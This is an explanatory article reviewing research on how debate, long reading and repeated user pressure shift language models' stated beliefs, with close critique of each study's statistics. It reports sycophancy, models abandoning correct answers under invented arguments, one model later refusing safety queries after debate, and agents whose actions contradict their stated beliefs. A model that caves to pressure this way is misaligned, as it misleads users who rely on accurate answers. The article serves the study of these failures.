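# How Long Conversations and User Pressure Shift a Language Model's Stated Beliefs

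## What counts as a belief in a language model, and how is a change in it measured?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. The same assistant may call an action wrong at the start of a chat and acceptable later, after a long argument, a long document, or repeated pressure from the user. Researchers call this a belief shift, meaning the difference between a model's answer in a fresh chat and its answer to the same question after some other text.

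It is not obvious that a language model has beliefs, and two answers from the same model can differ without any shift in belief.

### Why an earlier message matters

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay the same during a chat, but the context changes. The context is all the text the model receives when it writes its next reply, including the conversation so far.

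OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. If a turn is one user message and the model's reply, at the tenth turn the model receives nine complete turns plus the new message. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* likens this text to a "working memory", distinct from the training data, and adds that each reply becomes part of a later input. The model's earlier replies therefore affect its later answers, as the user's messages do.

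An earlier message can therefore change a later answer without any change in the model: the function stays the same and the input differs. There is a precise version of this. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved that for models built like Google's Gemma one can delete the context, make a small patch to the weights instead, and get exactly the same output. They checked the result on two small Gemma 3 models and found a near-perfect match. The patch is good for one token only, and the next token needs a new one. *Learning without training* (2025) gives the same picture: the output is what it would be if the model had quickly learned from the context, although no weight has moved. A long chat can thus act like a little extra training that ends with the chat. (Assistants with a memory feature are an exception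 of sorts, since they can carry text from old conversations into new ones. A "fresh" chat is only fresh with that feature off.)

### Beliefs, personas and stances

A model's propositional belief, as used here, is what its answers or actions imply about whether a statement is true or right. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. A stated belief is the answer the model gives when asked directly, such as "yes" when asked whether people should eat less meat. The same belief can show in the model's actions, for example when it is booking a dinner and picks a vegan restaurant.

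Philosophers disagree about what should count as a belief in a language model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn facts from a model because it stores information, but that this would not make its internal states beliefs, since a belief is correct only if it is true. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text that fits with P, when asked directly. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence across logically related statements, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation guides what the model does.

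Measuring a shift in belief depends in practice on whether one of a model's answers helps predict the next. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments) and gave each model 16 different prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, had to account for all 16 outputs. For the most capable models, predictions from some answers ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weak models did much worse. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all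 the other answers combined. These results give decent grounds for treating a strong model's stated belief as a measurement of something, though the experiment covered single decisions and not long conversations.

A model's actions still don't always match its stated beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a clinical decision. The decisions carried some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, although the gap was small for the strongest models. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more obvious mismatch in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where a model had to navigate a text maze. In three illustrative cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. Three cases are too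 few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a model's reports and actions can't be treated as interchangeable.

A model's persona and relational stance are also easy to confuse with its beliefs. A persona is the character the model plays, which can come from an instruction or from training. A model told to play a seventeenth-century physician may recommend bloodletting for a fever, but that is weak evidence of what it would recommend outside the role. A relational stance is how the model positions itself toward the user. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) scores this stance from 0, where a reply steers the user toward other people, to 6, where the model presents itself as the user's only support. Two of Chen's sample replies are warm and begin with the same reassurance, "I'm here with you", but one goes on to suggest messaging a sister that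 night, while the other tells the user that nobody else understands them.

### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose a model calls an action wrong, the user objects for several turns, and the model then calls it acceptable. Three different explanations could produce the same reply. The user may have given a good argument that changed the model's judgement, in which case its answers to related questions and its actions should have changed too. The model may be complying, giving this user the wanted answer while its other outputs stay the same. Or it may be role-playing a character who has been persuaded. Some researchers also interpret changes inside the model as role-play.

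Sycophancy, a well-known form of compliance, is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with first showing it at scale, using test questions that models had written, and Sharma and colleagues with tracing it to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Later benchmarks widened the idea to include social sycophancy, which is excessive care for the user's self-image. A change of answer looks sycophantic when the user applied pressure through disagreement, insistence or an appeal to status but gave no new evidence.

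A model that gives way under challenge may have rechecked its work and corrected a mistake. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the SycEval benchmark therefore separates "progressive" changes, from wrong to right, from "regressive" ones, from right to wrong. On mathematical and medical questions with escalating rebuttals, progressive changes were more common, so counting every change as sycophancy would have been misleading. Changes on moral questions can't be sorted this way because there is no answer key.

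Researchers can try to detect compliance by asking the model again where the person applying the pressure cannot see the reply. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Believed but Not Said*, using groups of ten model-driven agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In one condition, three of the ten were adversaries pushing a false answer. After each round, the experimenters asked every ordinary agent the question in a separate call hidden from the group. In turns after exposure to the false claim, the agents gave the false answer privately 51.6% of the time but endorsed it publicly only 19.7% of the time. If the agents were merely being polite, they should have endorsed the false answer more often in public than in private.

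The visible conversation can understate a shift as well as overstate it. The private answer is also an output, produced with the last five rounds of the same discussion in the model's context, so we should not call it the real belief. Agreement between private answers, public answers and actions makes it more likely that the model has revised its judgement, but none of them establishes this alone.

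### The basic measurement

Write x for a question, y for an answer and c for the context that comes before the question. A model does not have one answer to x but a probability for each possible answer, p(y | x). The measurement, in the form given by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compares

p(y | x) in a fresh chat with p(y | x, c) after the context c.

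For actions, put the chosen action a in place of y.

When the answers are categories, such as "wrong" and "acceptable", the usual summary is the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the second answer differs from the first. It is simple, but it can miss a large drop in confidence, such as from 95% to 55%, and it doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure.

The alternative is to ask the model to rate its agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. If a model moves from 20 to 40 on one question and from 80 to 60 on another, the raw changes of +20 and −20 cancel out when averaged, even though both ratings moved toward neutral. Geng and colleagues therefore subtract the first rating from the later one and reverse the sign if the first rating was above 50. A positive score then means that the model moved toward the opposite side of the scale, and a negative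 score means that its original view became stronger.

| First rating | Later rating | d | Sign | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 70 | +40 | keep | +40 |
| 80 | 60 | −20 | reverse | +20 |
| 60 | 75 | +15 | reverse | −15 |

The mean is (40 + 20 − 15) / 3 = +15. Only the first item crossed the midpoint, so the flip rate for the same three items is one in three. The average distance moved, ignoring direction, is 25. None of these numbers is wrong, but a reader who sees just one of them will form a rather different impression from a reader who sees another. (A first rating of exactly 50 has no side to move away from, and the formula gives it no sign.)

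### Why a retest without added context is needed

Models usually pick their words partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. Take a model that gives answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and ask it the same question in two fresh chats. The answers differ if the first is A and the second B, or the other way round:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability p, and is asked the same question twice independently, its answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p) even if its belief hasn't shifted. This apparent flip rate is 9.5% at p = 0.95, 32% at p = 0.8, and 50% when the model is evenly split. A reported flip rate of 35% could therefore be strong evidence of a shift on questions where p is 0.95, but no evidence of one on questions where the model is evenly split.

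The direction-aligned score has the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose a model's rating is 40 or 60 with equal chance, whatever came before. If the first rating is 40, the second averages 50, so the score averages +10. If the first is 60, the second also averages 50, and the score averages +10 after the sign reversal. Random variation alone therefore looks like a ten-point move away from the initial position, because the first rating determines which direction counts as "away".

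Repeating the question without the added context shows how often the answer flips by chance, but subtracting that rate from the flip rate with the context doesn't give the exact size of the shift. If a model answers A 80% of the time without the context, two such runs will disagree 32% of the time. If the context lowers the chance of A to 50%, the expected flip rate is 50%, which is 18 points above that baseline, although the chance of A fell by 30 points. If the context instead raises the chance of A to 95%, the expected flip rate is 23%, below the baseline. It is cleaner to ask many times with and without the context and compare how often each answer comes up.

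The right retest depends on what is being measured. For the effect of the whole context, the baseline is how often answers differ between two fresh chats. To measure the effect of a single message, researchers have to keep everything else the same, including the model's first answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) does this by replaying a conversation with and without the user's line of pressure, then subtracting the rate of change without it from the rate with it. This baseline can differ from the one for fresh chats. On the paper's moral questions, models changed an earlier answer that was still in the context far less often than independent draws would predict. On deeper arithmetic problems, one Claude model's rate of change reached 26% even without pressure, and without the subtraction those changes would be wrongly attributed to the user.

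### Asking without disturbing the conversation

To follow a shift as it develops, one has to ask the test question more than once, but the question and the model's reply would become part of the context. The model might then stick to its reply or treat the repeated question as a hint that something was wrong. Asking people for their beliefs can also contaminate what they do next, as Yamin and colleagues note, and with people there is no good way to avoid this.

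An experimenter can question a language model mid-conversation without affecting later turns, because the conversation is only text. The experimenter copies the conversation at the point of interest, adds the test question to the copy, records the answer, discards the copy and continues the original. The added question is called an off-trajectory probe question. Chen uses this method on conversations of up to 36 turns, always with the same neutral question. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) applies it to a model that has to keep a secret choice in mind. After every turn, the model is asked in an isolated copy of the dialogue which item it picked. The drift rate is the number of changes in its answer divided by the number of turns.

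Some experimenters read the probabilities of the possible answer tokens instead of a written answer, which removes sampling noise. *BayesBench* (2026) does this with a story about a personal conflict, presented in pieces. After each piece, it asks in a copy of the conversation whether the narrator was in the wrong, with options A and B. It asks twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and averages the two readings to offset any preference for the letter A. Such readings are not always fine-grained. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which puts yes-or-no questions to a copy of the conversation during a persuasion attempt, 83.3% of the readings were close to a full yes or a full no.

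Asking the question in a copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting the original, but the question's wording can still affect the answer. In the persuasion experiment, for example, the prompt includes an instruction to reflect rigorously on the conversation so far, and a model might answer differently without it. The fresh-chat question therefore has to match the later one as closely as possible, or part of the measured shift will come from the difference in wording.

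## How far do a model's answers shift after long discussion or long reading?

Geng and colleagues tested six models released in 2025. After ten rounds of debate with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its answer on 54.7% of a set of moral and safety questions. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading a long text. The reading experiment gives better evidence of a real shift than the debate does.

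### What the models did between the two questions

Each run has three stages: the question in a fresh chat, a task that fills the context, and the same question again. The task takes one of four forms:

- In debate, two models take opposite sides and argue for ten rounds, using whatever strategy they like.
- In persuasion, one model tries to change the other's mind over ten rounds with an assigned technique: facts, appeals to values, appeals to social norms, empathy, or "elite cues", which means citing respected people who agree.
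- In reading, the model receives a book or speech, cut off at 80,000 words, and summarises the parts that capture its spirit.
- In research, an agent running on the model searches the web for material about the same book or speech and summarises what it finds.

The debates and persuasion attempts used 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas, with three runs of each, so each percentage for one model in one condition is based on about 180 trials. Each safety query was a request that one model accepted and another refused. One was for a guide to giving public officials tokens of appreciation under a fictional law that permits it. Language models wrote the dilemmas from moral principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. In one dilemma, street artists have a permit to assemble but not to use loudspeakers, and the city must decide whether to allow the show.

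The reading and research experiments used 51 political questions, on subjects from gun control to stock buybacks, and 14 texts. Seven texts lean conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven lean progressive, including a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders.

Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour. For the dilemmas, they asked the model what it would do in a role such as city official. For the political questions, they gave it software tools and a job to finish. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which side the action favoured. This method works better for some items than for others. In the immigration task, the model sits at a border terminal and must approve or deny a French business traveller whose documents are missing. The judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official with quite liberal views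 might also turn away someone without papers.

The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second. The persuasion column is for the technique of giving facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
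| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

### Debate and persuasion

In Geng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 switched sides more often when the other model used facts (72.7%) than in open debate (54.7%), but its ratings on a 0-to-100 scale moved about equally far from its starting position (29.4 points with facts and 29.2 in debate). Of the five techniques, appeals to values made it switch sides least often (60.8%) but moved its ratings the most (35.6 points). The percentages count only switches, however small or large the change in rating, so these data don't show that facts persuade GPT-5 better than values do.

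The choice of opponent also matters. Geng and colleagues paired models from different companies and wrote separate dilemmas for the two closed models and the two open ones, so GPT-5's opponent was apparently Claude. GPT-5's high figure and Claude's low one may therefore both reflect GPT-5's tendency to give way to Claude. Geng and colleagues offer a similar explanation: Claude often refuses the safety queries, and its refusals tend to convince the other model that the request is harmful.

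A model that accepts a request and later refuses it may not have changed its beliefs about right and wrong. It may have noticed a risk it had missed, or become more cautious because the conversation had focused on harm. The published percentages combine the safety queries with the dilemmas, so readers can't tell how much of GPT-5's 54.7% comes from changes in whether it refused a request.

A less obvious problem is that Geng and colleagues picked questions on which the two models disagreed, which makes sense for a debate but tends to select unstable answers. Suppose two models both lean 80% towards answer A but happen to disagree when asked. If such chance disagreements go into the test set and the same answers serve as the first measurement, then on a second asking the model that said A will flip 20% of the time and the model that said B will flip 80% of the time, an average of 50% without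 any debate. Answers would flip far less often on questions where the models firmly disagree, and readers can't tell from the paper how many of the 60 items are of each kind.

Geng and colleagues don't describe a retest without the added context, which would have helped separate the effect of the context from random variation. Their results on conversation length are a partial substitute. They used facts and empathy to try to persuade GPT-5 and Claude over two to ten rounds. Changes in behaviour grew considerably as the conversation got longer, which random variation wouldn't produce. Changes in stated belief appeared in the early rounds and then levelled off. This could mean that persuasion shifts stated beliefs quickly, or that there was a high rate of chance flips from the start.

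It is unclear how well these results carry over to human users. The prompt tells each model that it is discussing with "another agent" how best to respond to a user's query, and this opponent can sustain ten rounds of fluent argument. Real users might move a model less because they argue less well, or more because training has taught the model to satisfy them.

### Reading

Geng and colleagues break the reading results down by text, which makes them easier to interpret. Grok 4's 27.2% is the average over all 14 texts, although they attribute it in the abstract to reading texts from the opposing side. The seven conservative texts changed 34% of Grok 4's answers on average, and the seven progressive ones changed 20%. Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a set of policy proposals for a conservative US administration, each changed 51%.

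The other models with text-by-text results show the same asymmetry. Conservative texts changed 27% of Claude's answers and progressive texts 9%. For GPT-5 the averages are 15% and 6%. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' starting positions, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. GPT-5 began with the conservative answer on only 21.6% of the questions, so a progressive text could convert at most 21.6% of its answers, while a conservative text could convert up to 78.4%. If every changed answer moved in the text's direction, conservative texts converted about 19% of the answers open to them and progressive texts about 26%, so GPT-5 was no longer more responsive to conservative texts. In Claude, which began with the conservative answer on 31.4% of the questions, the same adjustment shrinks the asymmetry to about 40% against 29%.

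Larger shifts after conservative texts therefore don't mean that models find conservatives more convincing. In live argument, the opposite seems to be true. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models were more receptive to left-leaning than to right-leaning users, both in reconstructed conversations from the site Debate.org and in controlled experiments.

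The progressive texts look even weaker on the 0-to-100 ratings. After *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, Grok 4's ratings moved 56 points. After the progressive texts, no model's average rating moved more than 5 points, even though Grok 4 flipped on up to 27.5% of the forced choices. Most of those flips probably happened by chance or on questions where the model was nearly indifferent.

### How much of the reading effect is noise?

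First author Jiayi Geng writes in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that Geng and colleagues' statistical tests suggest the shifts are "not noise but systematic". The tests can't support that. One set checks whether the average share of changed answers is above zero. That share can't be negative, so any model that picks its words partly at random will pass if the sample is large enough. The other test shows that some models changed more answers than others, which could also happen if some models are noisier.

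The research condition provides better evidence because it happens to work as a control for chance changes. GPT-5 answered the same 51 questions after doing web research on the same 14 texts, and only 1.7% of its answers changed. Unless research made its answers steadier than usual, GPT-5 must rarely change its answers to these questions by chance, so nearly all of the change after reading is real. The evidence is weaker for Claude, which changed 10.6% of its answers after research and 18.4% after reading. DeepSeek changed 10.1% and 12.2%, a difference too small to mean much.

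The same comparison undermines the behaviour measure. In five of the six models, the share of changed actions after reading is within three points of the share after research. If 80,000 words of political philosophy change an agent's actions no more than a few web summaries do, much of the measured change is probably run-to-run variation. Geng concludes in the AIhub article that an agent can deny any change in its position while acting differently. That may happen, but the same pattern would appear if the measure of actions were noisier than the measure of opinions.

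Grok 4 is an exception. Four of the conservative texts changed between 59% and 70% of its actions, far more than research on the same texts did. (Its results for individual texts average 32.5%, not the 23.3% in the main table, and GPT-5's stated beliefs average 10.4% and not 13.5%. The paper doesn't explain either difference.)

A later study, *AMEL* (2026), includes a proper baseline. It tests how earlier verdicts in a conversation bias a model's next one, and the model judges every item ten times with a conversation history and ten times without. In a pilot without any history, 95.9% of the answers to an item agreed with the majority answer, so two fresh answers would differ roughly 8% of the time at most. Because the tasks are different, one can't subtract that 8% from Grok 4's 27.2%, but it gives an idea of how much chance variation to expect.

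### Longer texts, and why research had less effect

Geng and colleagues tested whether reading more of a text shifts a model's answers further by giving four closed models about 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of it. The shift generally kept growing with length when the models read two conservative books, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. When they read two progressive books, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, any shift came early, and models that hadn't shifted by then mostly didn't shift later.

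The limited room for progressive texts to shift answers could explain this too, because once the few conservative answers have changed, more pages can't shift the answers further. Geng and colleagues also chose these four books because they had already produced visible shifts, and a longer excerpt contains different arguments as well as more words. So the result doesn't show that length itself makes the shift grow. *AMEL*, by contrast, found that the model's bias stayed about the same whether 5 or 50 turns preceded the question, though those turns contained one-sided verdicts and no sustained argument.

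Research moved stated beliefs less than reading did in all six models. Geng and colleagues attribute this to how little text the agents collected. The prompt told the agents to extract the entire content of each source, but they often collected short excerpts and wrote brief summaries because of copyright restrictions set by the model providers. A model that researched *The Conservative Mind* had mostly read a little about the book, whereas a model in the reading condition had up to 80,000 words of Kirk's writing in its context. Web sources about a political book are also likely to include its critics, which would pull the model in both directions. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and an agent with access to full texts might shift as much as a model in the reading condition.

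### The masking test

A book might change a model's answer on gun control because it contains arguments on the subject, or because 80,000 words in a conservative voice make a conservative answer the natural continuation. Geng and colleagues tried to tell these two explanations apart by removing the sentences relevant to the topic.

The researchers ranked the sentences of each text by how close they were in meaning to each political question. To do this, they used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one version of the test, they blanked out the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences. In the other, they gave the language model only the closest sentences. They tested Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 on six texts and ten questions. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed.

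| What the model read | Grok 4, conservative texts | Grok 4, progressive texts | DeepSeek, conservative texts | DeepSeek, progressive texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 90.0 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| All but the closest 10 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| All but the closest 50 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| All but the closest 100 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All but the closest 200 | 90.0 | 53.4 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
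| Only the closest 10 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Only the closest 50 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Only the closest 100 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Only the closest 200 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Removing the sentences most relevant to the topic did not reliably remove the shift. The conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers both with and without the 200 most relevant sentences. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from the broader framing built up over the whole text rather than from specific information about the topic.

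The second half of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well. The paper reports that the closest sentences alone don't change answers as much, but for Grok 4 they nearly do. Ten sentences from a conservative book changed 76.7% of its answers, and fifty changed 90%. Grok 4 also shifted without the relevant sentences, which suggests that almost any part of these books was enough. DeepSeek hardly shifted in the first place. Each cell covers three texts and ten questions, so its drop from 16.7% to 6.7% is a drop from five changed answers to two.

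Blanking out 200 sentences also removes only about 5% of an 80,000-word text, which has 3,200 to 4,000 sentences at 20 to 25 words each. The rest probably still includes much that bears on the question in different words.

Grok 4's figures have a stranger problem. Its flip rates for the two groups of texts were 90% and 70%, and each question had only two possible answers. If the ten questions and the first answers were the same for both groups, as the description suggests, then at least 60% of the answers flipped to the same new answer after both conservative and progressive texts. A model absorbing the politics of the texts would not do that. Perhaps the first answers were unusual, or the questions differed between the groups. A neutral book of the same length would have exposed the problem, but the test didn't include one.

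Other research provides better evidence that framing can shift a model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries and found that their stance changed with the question's terminology, politically loaded premises, and the user's declared ideology. This makes framing a plausible explanation for the effect of books too, but it doesn't show that framing explains what happened to Grok 4.

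### Do more capable models shift more?

Geng writes in the AIhub article that models with higher capacity "often show larger belief shifts", and suggests that they absorb their context more deeply. Some of the paper's results fit this pattern. GPT-5 shifted more than GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's smaller open model, in debate, persuasion and reading. All four closed models changed more answers after reading than the two open ones.

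Other results don't support this claim. Claude 4 Sonnet moved about as little as GPT-OSS-120B in debate (24.9% against 24.4%), and DeepSeek V3.1 moved much further than Claude. GPT-5 was the most stable of the six models after research. The reading gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek is less than one point. The paper also doesn't measure capability, and the six models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, including how their makers trained them to handle politics. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis about long texts, since a model has to be able to use the material before the material can change its answers, but the data don't establish it as a general rule.

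(The article also describes Grok 4 as having been "trained" on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. It was not. The text was in its context, and the article itself says further down that the drift needs no parameter updates.)

### When the other party is a person

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues used people in place of the second model. They recruited 266 adults in the United States and assigned each a topic from a list of 50, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group argued with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another argued with a version that also had their personal details and earlier opinions. A control group read a statement against their view and reflected on it. Conversations lasted at least ten minutes and included at least five messages from the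 participant.

The researchers instructed the chatbot to oppose whatever the participant believed. On a five-point scale, people who talked to the standard chatbot changed their rating by 0.87 points on average, hardly more than the 0.75 points in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot moved by 1.19 points. With personal details the figures were 0.93 for people and 1.48 for the chatbot. (These averages cover 249 people, going by the group sizes, although the paper gives the analysed sample as 259.)

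In 89 of the 166 conversations, the gap between the two sides closed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 mainly because the participant did. The chatbot usually drifted towards the middle without fully adopting the participant's view.

This is not an even comparison of how firmly people and the chatbot hold their views, because the chatbot was defending a position from its instructions, which may have had little to do with what GPT-4o would say in a fresh chat. Its movement could be a return to its usual answer or a gradual failure to keep to the assigned role. Jiang and colleagues also took its starting position from the instruction and asked for a rating only at the end. The average starting gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 4, so the chatbot must have started at or near the end of the scale, where almost any movement brings it closer to the user. The control group's figure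 of zero for the chatbot can't serve as a baseline, because no conversation took place in that group.

Participants underestimated how much closer they and the chatbot had moved. After adjusting for the control group, the standard chatbot and its users ended up closer by 44% of the scale's length, but users estimated about 29%. At least half of these users rated the chatbot's agreeableness at the midpoint or higher.

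Participants and the chatbot both changed stance less often as these conversations went on, and after about twenty turns both mostly kept their positions. Participants argued most often through emotional appeals, and about 40% of these appeals preceded a change in the chatbot's stance. One participant called the sale of location data "dystopian" but gave no new fact about how the data are used. The chatbot, which had been defending the practice, replied that it can feel intrusive.

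## What happens when a user keeps insisting on a wrong answer?

Most later work on this question follows the pattern of two studies from 2023. In the FlipFlop experiment, published as *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues let a model answer a question and then challenged it with a line such as "Are you sure?". The challenge contains no information about the right answer, yet accuracy fell by 5 to 25%, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta. Xu, Lin and colleagues applied more pressure in *The Earth is Flat because...* (2023), known as the Farm study. They spent up to four turns trying to persuade models of a false claim, either by repeating it or by backing it with invented logic, invented authorities or appeals to emotion. Some models ended up agreeing that the Earth is flat.

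Researchers then moved to longer conversations. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested seventeen models in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-Turn Dialogues* and reported that the models conformed more as users repeated the pressure. However, a growing total of changed answers doesn't show that repeated pressure makes a model less resistant.

### Ten turns at a constant chance

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving up its answer each time the user objects, regardless of earlier objections. The model keeps its answer through one objection with probability 0.9 and through ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So about 65% of answers flip at least once in ten turns, even though the tenth objection is no more effective than the first.

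The quantity to look at is the chance of a flip at each turn among the answers that have held until then. Statisticians call this the hazard. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, write the share of answers still standing after turn t as

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

where h(t) is the hazard at turn t. If the user repeats the same message and h(t) goes up, the earlier turns have made the answer easier to overturn. If h(t) stays flat, they haven't.

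A falling hazard is harder to interpret, because answers differ in how firmly the model holds them. If half of a model's answers have a 50% chance of flipping at every turn and the other half never flip, the overall hazard is 25% at the first turn, 17% at the second and 10% at the third. It falls because the fragile answers drop out, even though no individual answer becomes firmer. The same process could hide a modest build-up of pressure on each answer that remains.

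Li and colleagues put up to eight hostile follow-ups to nine models, using 700 exam-type questions and keeping only conversations that began with a correct answer. Sudden jumps in meaning from one user message to the next made a wrong answer more likely. Surprisingly, a large total change in meaning over the conversation made it less likely, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models adapt. But a large total takes several turns to build up, so the pattern could also arise because conversations last longer when the model holds its answer more firmly.

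### Four turns of persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt the Farm procedure and report flips turn by turn, as the test for accumulation requires. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and whether a post contains hate speech. GPT-4o wrote the false arguments. After each persuasive turn, the researchers asked a probe question that did not become part of the conversation and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

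In the standard version of the test, GPT-4o-mini resisted all four turns on 71.7% of questions, averaged over the three subjects. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of the six models, did so on 3.5%. Larger models weren't always more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted on 49.3% of questions and the 72-billion version on 32.5%.

The next table converts the paper's counts into hazards. Each cell is the percentage of answers still standing that flipped at that turn. (The counts accompany an analysis of the models' confidence, so they probably come from runs in which the model also had to state how sure it was.)

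| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 75.4 | 56.5 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 55.5 | 56.8 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.8 | 30.1 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 46.5 | 31.3 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 40.8 | 39.4 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| All six | 41.6 | 33.9 | 10.3 | 5.6 |

For Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of all flips came at the first turn, when the user had stated the wrong claim but not yet argued for it. The invented arguments start at the second turn.

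GPT-4o-mini is the only model whose hazard clearly rises, from 6.7% on the first turn to 17.7% on the second. Accumulated pressure could explain this, but so could a stronger message, since the user first gives an argument on the second turn. After that, the hazard falls in every model, even though the user makes a new argument each turn.

The paper also gives an average "end turn" for each model, but this combines whether a model gave way with when it did, so it doesn't measure the average time at which answers flip. GPT-4o-mini's average on hate speech is 5.3, which is later than the last persuasive turn, so it must include the answers that never flipped, which the researchers coded as turn 6.

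Stated confidence shows gradual change more directly. When Huang, Kwak and An asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5, confidence in answers that eventually flipped started at about 4.2 on average and fell in each round before the flip. This is some evidence that the effect of pressure builds up before the answer changes. It is not conclusive, because the arguments changed from turn to turn and because conversations chosen for ending in a flip will tend to show a decline beforehand.

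Asking for confidence also changed how well the models held out. According to the abstract, it speeds up the loss of correct beliefs, but this was true on average for 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen 2.5-7B went from holding 61.1% of its hate-speech answers to 4.9%, but Mistral 7B's resistance on medical questions rose from 4.7% to 28.1%, and Llama 3.2-3B improved somewhat in all three subjects. Asking a model to state its confidence evidently affects the belief change being observed, and the effect depends on the model.

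### The same message ten times

A test of repetition alone has to keep the message the same. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model first answered 308 multiple-choice questions about patients. For each of the 216 it got right, a user then told it ten times, in identical words, that it was wrong. Some versions of the message added that the user was a physician or senior physician, that other physicians agreed, or that a specific other answer was correct.

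Disagreement alone changed the most answers, with 22.7% changing at least once. The rate was 16.0% when the user named a wrong answer and 8.3% when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

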